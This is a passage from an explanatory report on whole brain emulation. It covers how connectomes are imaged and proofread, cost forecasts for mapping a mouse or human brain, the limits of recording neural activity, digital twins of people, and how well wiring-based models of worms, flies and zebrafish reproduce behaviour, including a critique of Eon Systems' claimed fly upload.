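Making a connectome destroys the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how researchers fix the tissue's structure with chemicals, then remove the brain and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The sections have to be this thin because a neuron's finest branches can be less than 100 nanometres across, and a thicker slice would blur neighbouring branches together. An electron microscope then images every section in enough detail to show single synapses.

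Software turns the stack of flat images into three-dimensional cells. One program lines up the images, which is harder where the tissue has been cut into separate blocks. For a map of the male fruit fly, Google's researchers used a generative model to fill the small gaps between blocks, according to International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. A second program then traces the neurons. One of Google's tools for this, the flood-filling network, starts from a single pixel inside a cell and finds the other pixels that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*).

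The tracing program sometimes loses a thin branch between two sections and breaks one neuron into pieces, or fuses two neurons that touch. A single error near the base of a long axon can assign thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. People therefore proofread the result by comparing the traced shapes with the images, then joining or cutting pieces to fix errors. They also sort the neurons into types.

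Researchers once traced neurons entirely by hand. Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly study, recalls arriving as a graduate student in 1971 at the British laboratory that was mapping the roundworm *C. elegans*. The group had bought a large computer to do the tracing, but took about two years to realise that it was far too weak. They instead printed the images as photographs and followed each neuron with coloured markers. This was possible for a few hundred neurons, but Sebastian Seung, who co-led the first map of a whole adult fly brain, says in UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* that nobody could have reconstructed the fly brain by hand.

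### What the images leave out

An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. For example, different kinds of neurotransmitter receptors look the same in the images, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Researchers can label particular proteins before imaging, but only one or two kinds per section.

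The images also show little directly about which neurotransmitter a neuron releases or which ion channels sit in its membrane. These details help determine how strongly one neuron affects another and how easily each fires. The calculations in the last section gave every synapse a weight, but a connectome shows where each synapse is without measuring its weight. Modellers have to estimate the weights, for instance from the number of contacts between two cells, or adjust them until the model reproduces recorded activity.

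A connectome also records a brain at only one moment, and nobody can map the same brain again a year later to see what learning has changed. Combining the map with other data can recover some of that information. Januszewski and Jain report that a team led by Columbia University did this in 2026 for a small part of one elephantnose fish's brain, in the hindbrain, and produced the most complete account so far of how learning works in a vertebrate circuit.

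### The maps that exist

A 1979 article in *Scientific American* said it was no use asking for things such as the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. The Allen Institute's *The Digital Brain* quotes the line because the institute's researchers and their partners had just mapped such a cube, from a mouse, and had recorded activity in the same tissue. The table gives the main maps as of late 2026, but the proofreading figures for the mouse and human samples date from September 2025.

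| Tissue | What the map covers | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | The whole nervous system, 302 neurons; about ten animals mapped | Complete |
| Fruit fly, female | The whole brain, about 140,000 neurons | Complete |
| Fruit fly, male | Brain and nerve cord, more than 166,000 neurons | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish | The whole brain, imaged several times | In progress |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex: about 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | A small fraction of the neurons |
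| Human | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex: about 16,000 neurons | 104 neurons |

The fruit fly's brain is the largest animal brain that anyone has mapped completely. In 2020 the largest map covered half of a female's brain, with 25,000 neurons. A map of the whole female brain followed in 2024. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) then presented a map of the male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. It was published in *Cell* in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain count 125 million synaptic connections in the male map, while International Business Times Australia reports more than 300 million, so the two sources may be counting different things.

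In June 2026, another team published a combined map of a female fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that many of the fly's behaviours appeared to have no single command centre in the brain. Local circuits connected to the body part involved often controlled them. A map of the brain alone would have missed many of these circuits. This is a reason to emulate more than the brain, although it is unclear how far the finding applies to people.

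Researchers have mapped both sexes of the fly, so they can also compare wiring between individuals. Most neurons are the same in males and females, but some exist in only one sex and others exist in both but connect to different partners, so even a fly species has no single wiring diagram.

The software had traced several whole zebrafish brains by 2025, but a year later Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming. Their team has released a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, which contains a recording of activity across one larva's whole brain and a map of the same brain's wiring. Such pairs are very rare and useful for testing how well wiring predicts activity.

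The mouse and human samples are much smaller fractions of the brains they came from. The mouse cube is 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Its data take up 1.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the Allen Institute counts about 200,000 cells in it, including cells other than neurons. Projects under way in 2025 aimed for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse's brain. The human sample is about 0.00007% of a human brain. People had fully checked fewer than 1% of its neurons, and in the rest the software may have assigned some synapses to the wrong neuron.

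A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 400 times as many as the male fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. A human map would therefore have to cover about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's, the largest map finished so far, and most human neurons are also bigger and more branched than a fly's.

### What a mouse map would cost

The estimated cost of mapping a connectome has fallen quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices for the original worm connectome, and about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. These are best estimates covering everything from preparing the sample to proofreading.

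Two cost forecasts for the mouse, made less than three years apart, differ greatly. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published one in 2023. Max Schons published the other in January 2026 in the Asimov Press essay, which also summarises Wellcome's figures. The table's cost per neuron for each forecast is the total cost divided by 70 million neurons.

| Map | Total cost | Cost per neuron | Time |
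|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, original map | About $5 million | $16,500 | Published 1986 |
| Zebrafish, recent work | – | About $100 | – |
| Mouse, Wellcome (2023) | $7.2–21.3 billion | $100–300 | Up to 17 years |
| Mouse, Schons (2026) | $100 million | About $1.40 | About 5 years |

Wellcome's forecast is close to the cost per neuron of the zebrafish work. Schons's forecast requires about one-seventieth of that cost, for much larger neurons.

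Nearly all the difference comes from proofreading. Wellcome allowed $200–300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, and $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Proofreading was at least 97% of the total. Zanichelli and colleagues think the latest AI tools have brought its cost down to about that of imaging, which would reduce Wellcome's estimate to about $400–600 million. Schons's figure is lower than Wellcome's imaging budget alone, so it depends on cheaper imaging as well as cheaper proofreading. He bases it on three recent advances, each demonstrated so far at a much smaller scale than a mouse brain or with less detail than a connectome requires.

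In the first method, expansion microscopy, researchers fill the tissue with a polymer that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly, until the tissue is about 20 times longer in each direction. Two points 20 nanometres apart then sit 400 nanometres apart, which an ordinary light microscope can resolve. The method also keeps proteins in place, so researchers can label receptors and other molecules that electron microscopy misses. The drawback is that twentyfold swelling in each direction multiplies volume by 8,000, so a mouse's brain of half a cubic centimetre would fill about four litres.

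The most advanced version that keeps enough detail to trace every neuron is LICONN. According to the LessWrong post, it imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope, with optics that nobody had tuned for speed. At that speed, one microscope would take nearly 400 years to image a mouse brain. Around 80 microscopes would take five years, and buying that many would be a large but not absurd purchase. Other groups have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, though at lower resolution. Schons's estimate assumes that one system can eventually offer both the speed and the detail.

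Protein barcodes are the second advance. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, developed a way to make neurons produce different combinations of proteins, which coloured antibodies make visible. If the tracing program loses track of a branch, it can look for a fragment of the same colour on the other side of the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues described this in 2025 as a proof of concept. The method needs living cells to make the proteins, so it would be hard to use on a donated human brain.

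PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google released in May 2025, is the third and the closest to routine use. Schons puts its proofreading speed at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). At that speed, proofreading would take about 15,000 hours for one cubic millimetre and 7.4 million hours for a mouse brain. Finishing a mouse brain in five years would require 170 streams of proofreading running day and night. Google's researchers have since improved the system by training it on artificial neurons, but Januszewski and Jain wrote in September 2026 that checking and labelling the cells in a map of a fly's brain still takes years of human effort.

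Zanichelli and colleagues judged in 2025 that the new tools made it affordable to map volumes of about a cubic millimetre, but that the various strengths of expansion microscopy had yet to be combined. Schons's forecast is therefore a plausible target, and Wellcome's assumption that people would do most of the correction already looks out of date. But the $100 million figure depends on methods that nobody has yet run together on even one per cent of a mouse's brain.

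### From a mouse to a person

At Schons's cost per neuron, a human map would cost about $120 billion. At the zebrafish cost per neuron, it would cost $8.6 trillion. These figures are not forecasts, since human neurons differ from those behind both estimates, but they show how much the cost depends on whether the cheaper methods work.

The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that for a human brain, which is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's, scanning alone would take one electron microscope 190,000 years and currently cost on the order of $100 billion. One light microscope would take 900,000 years at LICONN's demonstrated speed. Finishing in ten years would require 19,000 electron microscopes or 90,000 light microscopes.

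Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing the images would take about 1 exabyte (1,000 petabytes) for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes for a human one. The best compression methods have reduced such data by up to 128 times, which would bring the human total to between 16 and 22 exabytes. All of this is a matter of money and engineering, because a fixed brain doesn't change, so a project can image it for as long as necessary and add machines to go faster.

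Wellcome's projection once convinced Schons that brain emulation was absurd. He now thinks it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades. The mapping estimates only partly support this view, because an emulation also needs recordings of brain activity, which face a different kind of obstacle.

### Recording a brain at work

Recording methods differ in how many neurons they reach and how fast they measure. In calcium imaging, neurons carry a fluorescent protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires. A microscope can follow very many cells this way, but the glow changes slowly and most systems measure each neuron only 1 to 30 times a second, so they often miss individual spikes. Electrodes detect spikes to the millisecond but reach only hundreds or a few thousand neurons along the probe's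 path. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's voltage, has some of the advantages of both. In zebrafish larvae it has come close to recording tens of thousands of neurons at the speed of spikes, but only for short periods.

By September 2025, no method had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues use for a whole brain. The closest recordings covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about 50% of the worm's 302 neurons. In mice, the largest recording covered about a million neurons in the cortex, a little over 1% of the brain. Human recordings came from small areas in patients who had electrodes for medical reasons.

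These figures overstate how much researchers have recorded, because measuring a neuron five times a second doesn't capture all of its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of useful measurements per neuron per second, up to 200. The whole mouse brain would need 14 billion measurements a second. Recording a million neurons at the usual speeds of calcium imaging gives 1 to 30 million, at most 0.2% of that.

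Recording has improved by about a hundredfold on this measure since 2008. The improvement may well continue in small animals such as zebrafish larvae, which are transparent, so a microscope can image the whole brain. Mammals are much harder to record because their brain tissue scatters light, and microscopes cannot pick out single cells more than about a millimetre below the surface, roughly the depth of a mouse's cortex. A stronger beam reaches a little further but heats the tissue, and neurons tolerate only slight warming. Surgeons can place electrodes much deeper, but each electrode can separate the spikes of only the cells within about a tenth of a millimetre. Covering a whole brain would take an enormous number of electrodes, and each one displaces and damages the tissue around it.

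For these reasons, Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Their goal for the next decade is to record 100 million neurons, enough for a whole mouse brain but about a thousandth of the neurons in a human brain. They note that physical limits may prevent researchers from going further after that. More money alone will not remove these limits, because a living brain cannot be sliced, swollen or kept under a microscope for years.

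Better instruments would still leave two other gaps. Most recordings last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still, so researchers see little of its natural behaviour. They also capture almost none of the brain's chemical signals, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of substances that modulate neurons.

Recording neurons is also not enough to work out what causes what. If two neurons always fire together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both. Researchers can tell the difference by switching one of them on with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a systematic programme of such experiments in small animals, because recordings alone often fit several models equally well.

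### Guessing activity from structure

If nobody can record a whole mammalian brain, researchers might instead predict what each neuron does from its wiring and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules for these predictions in worms, flies and fish, where scientists can both record and map the brain of the same animal, and then applying them to maps of larger brains. Tests of models built from small connectomes are the first check on whether this is possible. The rules would also have to hold across species whose neurons differ greatly in size and shape, and nobody has shown that they do.

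One encouraging result goes in the opposite direction, predicting structure from activity. Stanford University (2025) describes a "digital twin" of the mouse's visual cortex, an artificial network trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. The twin of one mouse predicted the locations and types of thousands of neurons and the connections between them. The researchers confirmed these predictions against electron microscope images of that mouse's brain, from the same project that produced the cubic millimetre map. Activity and structure must therefore carry a good deal of information about each other, but predicting the activity of a brain that nobody has recorded is still some way off.

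### Digital twins of people

In people, the whole living brain can be observed only from outside the skull. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that neurons produce and can track changes millisecond by millisecond, but it locates them poorly. Neither method can resolve a single neuron. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contained about 16,000 neurons, so even a scan with a resolution of one millimetre averages the activity of thousands of cells at every point.

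An international team has nevertheless used such scans to build personal models for 6,986 people in 16 countries, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*. Each model has 90 connected regions and simulates the average activity of groups of neurons in each region. The team adjusted the models until they reproduced each person's fMRI signals. In a comparison of 2,018 participants, personal models fitted the recorded activity 12% better on average than models built for a group. The models also correlated weakly (0.266 on average) with the volume of grey matter in each region, which was not used in the fitting. They are useful for studying ageing and dementia, but the fit does not show that they can predict who will become ill. Each region stands for well over a hundred million neurons, so the models are not evidence that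 anyone can copy a brain.

Other teams train large neural networks to predict brain scans. Meta's TRIBE v2 was trained on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI data from 720 people, and predicts the response to video, sound and text at 70,000 points in the brain. According to The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts*, its predictions often matched a group's average response better than a single person's scan did, partly because individual scans are noisy. Its accuracy was still improving as the researchers added data. Predicting the average response is useful for planning experiments, but a copy of one person's brain has to capture what is particular to that brain.

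In November 2026 Stanford University announced a much larger data-gathering effort, the Stanford Digital Brain Project. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years. That is about 140 hours per person, compared with less than an hour and a half in Meta's dataset. Volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes and do tasks that involve attention, memory and language. They will do this in two scanners in turn, a powerful fMRI scanner that shows where brain activity occurs and a wearable MEG helmet that shows when. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports that, as of 11 November, the team was still waiting for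 ethics approval to recruit participants.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes what it calls the super-resolution modelling hypothesis. It predicts that a model forced to match two kinds of brain scan, together with people's behaviour, will describe brain activity in more detail than either scan does, and that this detail could rival recordings from inside the skull. Combining the scans can narrow down where and when something happened, but many patterns of firing among 16,000 neurons produce the same average signal, so a model that predicts the average perfectly may still have the wrong pattern. The planned tests use new conditions, other groups' datasets and simpler models for comparison, but only recordings from inside the brain could show whether the extra detail is real.

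The Transmitter noted that questions remained about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. Nine days later, its article *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reported a wider disagreement over such models. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars because they expect that training networks on ever more brain data will work as well as this approach did for language. In *The Journal of Neuroscience*, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps to explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body. A model that explains nothing can still be useful, for example in choosing where to stimulate a patient's brain, but for an emulation the question of explanation is decisive.

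"Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement", a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, argues that measurement limits all such projects. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, who led the review, defines a digital twin as a model of one specific person that keeps changing as new data arrive from that person's brain. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* explains the review's proposed scale for ranking these models. The scale rates models by how detailed and complete the measurements behind them are and how readily researchers can update those measurements, and it gives little weight to the number of neurons simulated. A simulation with 86 billion neurons could therefore rank low if most of its wiring were guessed.

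Electron microscopy needs fixed tissue, so the review does not expect anyone to map every synapse in a living person. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the review instead recommends that researchers use electron microscopy on small samples, add statistical maps of cell types and connections over larger areas, and fit the result to one person with MRI scans of the whole brain.

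A twin built this way would take its most detailed data from other people's tissue and its coarsest from the person being copied. If a memory depends on which synapses grew stronger, neither statistics from other brains nor an MRI scan can recover it. The twin might still predict how the person would respond to a drug, but it would fall short of the minimum that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation, which includes a complete connectome with verified synapses.

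## Tests on small animals: whether a copied wiring diagram behaves like the original

Researchers building a digital twin of a person have to guess most of that person's wiring. Those who model a worm or a fly can start from a complete map, so they can ask the more basic question of whether a simulation built from an animal's own wiring diagram behaves like the animal. Like the maps, the answer matters mainly for predictions about brain emulation.

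### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White published a nearly complete map of the connections between them. Forty years later, nobody has built a model that neuroscientists accept as an emulation of the worm.

In the magazine Asterisk, a researcher who is trying to build one attributes this to missing data. Like other connectomes, the map left out the strength of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells. For decades the only way to measure these was patch clamping, in which a researcher places an electrode on each cell, and one person could record only about three cells at once. The 1986 map also combined five worms, and the same neuron can differ from one worm to the next.

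Modellers therefore had to fill in the missing values themselves. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University released a model of the circuits that control the worm's movement. The team used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react to a poke on the head as a real one would. The model did little else, and its reaction was weak evidence that the values were right, since very many combinations of values could produce the same reaction.

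OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, began in 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili posted a new year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. By early 2011 he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, had a team working to build a complete, realistic, open-source simulation of the worm. The project published papers and models, but for the past decade a lack of data has kept it from getting much closer to a realistic brain. David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned to collect such data by using light to stimulate neurons in living worms many thousands of times. In 2011 he wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned his project in 2012.

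Zanichelli and colleagues describe later worm simulations in which neurons move a mechanical body through its surroundings, and the movement changes what the worm senses. These reproduce some basic behaviours, but matching a few behaviours still doesn't determine most of the values. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that other modellers have fitted whole-brain worm models to recordings of neural activity. Those recordings give a model much more to match, although the best ones cover only about half of the worm's neurons.

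Researchers now propose to measure the electrical properties of every neuron and the strength of every connection, which the map lacks. Under the plan in Asterisk, they would use light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole cross-section of the animal at once and are fast enough to follow calcium signals throughout a living worm's brain. Because worms differ, they would record from thousands of them during many kinds of behaviour. They would then estimate the missing values with a machine-learning method that searches for formulas to fit the data.

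The optogenetic experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend would produce an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences every other neuron. A map of 302 neurons would cover about 91,000 ordered pairs, which is a lot of work but conceivable. A map of the fly's 140,000 neurons would cover about 20 billion.

By the standard of success in Asterisk, a simulated worm on a simulated dish should respond to a poke or a flash of light as a real worm would, and its behavior should not drift further from a real worm's over time. No existing model meets this standard.

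### A model of the whole fly brain

The clearest success so far comes from the fruit fly, even though it has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. This is partly because the researchers asked their model narrower questions. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections from the first complete map of a female fly's brain, then checked what happened when they stimulated particular cells.

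Every neuron in the model is a point neuron with the same properties. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and it fires when the voltage reaches −45. Each spike raises or lowers a receiving neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells. The direction depends on the sending neuron's neurotransmitter, which software had predicted. The researchers took nearly all the other values from earlier work on flies and adjusted only one, the voltage change from a single synapse, which they set at 0.275 millivolts.

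In the model, that push fades within milliseconds, while the voltage responds more slowly, so one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive through roughly 160 excitatory synapses at about the same moment. No neuron fires by itself, so the whole model is silent until someone stimulates it.

Shiu and colleagues started with feeding, because that circuit begins and ends inside the mapped brain. Taste neurons bring signals in, and motor neurons carry signals out to the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. Most other movements depend on the nerve cord, which this map did not include. The researchers made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire at 10 to 200 spikes per second. At the lowest rate 45 neurons responded, and at the highest 455 did, including MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. MN9 responded more strongly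 on the side opposite the sugar, which fits the way real flies curve the proboscis towards food.

A control experiment showed that this depended on the fly's particular wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in all 100 simulations with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers shuffled the strengths at random.

They then compared the model with live flies, using some earlier experiments and many new ones. In the largest test, they used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis lifted. The table shows how several groups of predictions turned out.

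| What the model had to predict | Cell types | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether switching on the cells lifts the proboscis | 106 | 101 |
| That cells known to respond to sugar do so | 10 | 10 |
| That switching on those same cells extends the proboscis | 10 | 8 |
| That cells known to be necessary for the response to sugar are necessary | 5 | 3 |
| Whether silencing the cells weakens the response to water | 11 | 9 |

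Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Without the 106 in the large test, the figure was 84%. The lower number is more informative, because only 14 of the 106 cell types in the large test lifted the proboscis when switched on, so a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87% on that test. The fly model scored 95%, identifying 10 of the 14 with one false positive, which is a good result for a model with one adjustable number and no training.

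Some of its correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that a little-studied group of taste neurons that respond to low concentrations of salt might attract flies. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a response to very strong sugar. Both predictions held in live flies. In a test on grooming, the model correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a cell it connects to directly through 78 synapses. In the model, three inhibitory neurons between them appeared to be the reason, but the researchers had not yet tested this in flies.

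The model's failures are just as useful, because several have a plausible cause. One type of neuron, called Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. It inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so it probably works by lifting that neuron's inhibition of others. Every neuron in the model is silent at rest, so there is no inhibition to lift. Another type, Usnea, appears to depend on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act far from a synapse and that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues connect this with recent work on the worm, which found that wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread from one neuron to others.

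The model therefore predicts which cells take part in a short chain from sensation to movement. Its creators do not expect its exact firing rates to be right. Nearly all of the tests concerned two well-studied behaviours, feeding and antennal grooming, so the 91% score does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

### Filling in the missing values by training

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took a different approach to the values missing from a connectome. They knew that one part of the fly's visual system detects motion, so they built a network with that circuit's wiring, trained it to detect motion and checked whether its neurons behaved like the fly's.

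The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. The researchers assumed that neurons of one type share the same properties and that the strength of a connection grows with its number of synapses. This left 734 values to find, compared with well over a million for a network without the map. They showed the network video clips and adjusted those values until a small decoding program could read the motion in each clip from the network's activity. They did not train it on any recordings of a fly's neurons.

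The researchers repeated the training 50 times from different starting points and compared the ten best networks with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Together, the ten networks correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established it. They also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the cells that detect moving edges.

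Accurate predictions required both the map and the training. Networks with the right wiring but random values predicted responses to brightness well but to the direction of motion poorly. Networks built using only which types of cell connect, without the connections between individual cells, predicted activity poorly even after training.

The wiring map and the task together did not fully determine how the cells behaved. For one kind of T4 cell, the 50 networks fell into three groups, in which the cell preferred upward motion, downward motion or neither. Real cells of this kind prefer upward motion. The upward group performed best on the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 for the downward group. A single recording from a live fly would rule out the downward group and correct the predictions for two of the cell types that feed into T4. In a small circuit,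 then, a few well-chosen recordings can settle much of what the map and the task leave open. Choosing them depended on knowing the circuit's task, and nobody can state the task of most of the human cortex so precisely.

### Eon Systems' simulated fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate human brains, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and starts to eat. Michael Andregg, who runs the company, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). Two days later, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company described the fly far more cautiously, as a combination of existing models and a work in progress.

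By that account, the brain is the model of Shiu and colleagues, and Philip Shiu now works for the company. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints, built from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the simulated legs touch sugar, or virtual dust lands on the antennae, the program stimulates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then turns the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body. Two neurons control steering, one controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.

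The company's team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect each movement. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, but the demonstration uses only a handful. Programs trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The company compares this to predicting roughly what a car will do from the positions of its steering wheel and pedals, without modeling the engine. The simulated fly also has a visual system, taken from the work of Lappalainen and colleagues, but the company calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

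The demonstration leaves out the roughly 15,000 neurons in a living fly's nerve cord that turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated steps. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the brain model could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same, because the simulated body can already do all three. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the neural activity shown beside the fly comes from the visual model, while a different model steers the body. A viewer would naturally assume that the activity on screen was producing the movements.

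The 91% figure almost certainly comes from the 2024 study, where it is the share of the 164 predictions that held. The four ingredients that Andregg lists beside it (the connections, their strengths, whether each neuron excites or inhibits, and the simple neuron model) describe the earlier model, which had no body. The company's technical account gives no accuracy figure for the simulated fly. Its launch text, reposted as Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives the bodiless model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the 101 correct answers out of 106 in the large test. Neither number measures how well the simulated fly walks, grooms or finds food. In December 2026, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) still wrongly gave 91% as the accuracy of Eon's demonstration.

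Neuroscientists interviewed for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) wanted different evidence. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said that the company should compare the fly's behaviour with real data on clearly defined measures, and noted that "the fly does not fly". Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal asked for enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. Andregg stood by the claim but conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica, and said that uploading comes in degrees.

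Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team replied with an experiment. They connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. Walking is therefore poor evidence that the brain model controlling a simulated fly resembles a fly's brain. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model that Eon used, thinks that almost any random network attached to NeuroMechFly in this way might walk. Researchers can test a model by scrambling its wiring and seeing whether the behaviour survives, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding in 2024. Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to judge whether its fly would do better than a random network. Shiu partly agreed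 with the critics, and told The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

The same caution applies to other projects that train a connectome to move a body. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues used the fly's wiring as a controller and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful actions. The controller moved a simulated fly stably through a range of tasks. A network with the fly's wiring can therefore learn to walk, but the training might have produced a way of walking that no fly uses.

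After the release of the male fly's map, hobbyists posted videos of fly brains playing the games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the code behind such videos and found that most of the projects did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* player had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault is more hopeful about the map, because it includes the nerve cord, which could let a brain model reach the muscles through the fly's own circuits. Doing this with the wiring intact is still an open research problem.

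### Predicting activity in zebrafish

Researchers can compare a model's activity with the animal's instead of judging the model by its body. Larval zebrafish suit this best, because researchers have come closer to recording the whole brain in them than in any other animal. *ZAPBench* (2025) is a shared test in which modellers receive recordings of activity across a zebrafish's brain and predict the activity that follows, so different methods can be compared on the same data. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025) describes a related approach that forecasts activity from three-dimensional video of the brain.

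Such a test becomes much more useful once the wiring of the same fish is available. Modellers could then make each forecast with and without the connectome and compare the accuracy to see how much the wiring adds. Some smaller models already use partial wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues cite one that accurately predicts activity in the circuit that holds the eyes steady. They also cite models with a body that reproduce the fish's tendency to swim along with a moving scene.

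A model could score well on a forecasting test without being an emulation. Calcium signals change slowly, so a program that repeats the latest value will be nearly right a moment later, and a more sophisticated program can learn which patterns tend to follow one another without learning what causes them. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want tests to also cover behaviour and the response to switching particular neurons on or off. The Carboncopies Foundation likewise argues that an emulation should score well only if its neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, including when the animal is not performing a task.

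### Larger brains and memory

One result from the fly study may well carry over to bigger brains. Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked partly because each neuron connects to only a few others, which leaves fewer values to find. They tested this on artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, where they knew the right answer. When 10% of the possible connections were present, the activity of a copy built from the wiring and the task had a correlation of 0.85 with the original's. When 80% were present, the correlation fell to 0.38. If the copy also had rough estimates of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 in every case. Brains of all sizes have sparse wiring, and a map that also shows the strength of each connection would help further.

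The fly has other advantages that humans lack. The researchers could check their predictions because geneticists had bred flies in which light switches on one type of neuron, and nobody can run such a screen on a person. Mineault also points out that wiring follows similar patterns from one fly to the next and largely determines what the circuits do, whereas much of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning. A wiring diagram with average connection strengths might therefore work fairly well for a fly's reflexes but fail for the parts of a human brain that store knowledge of a language or a profession.

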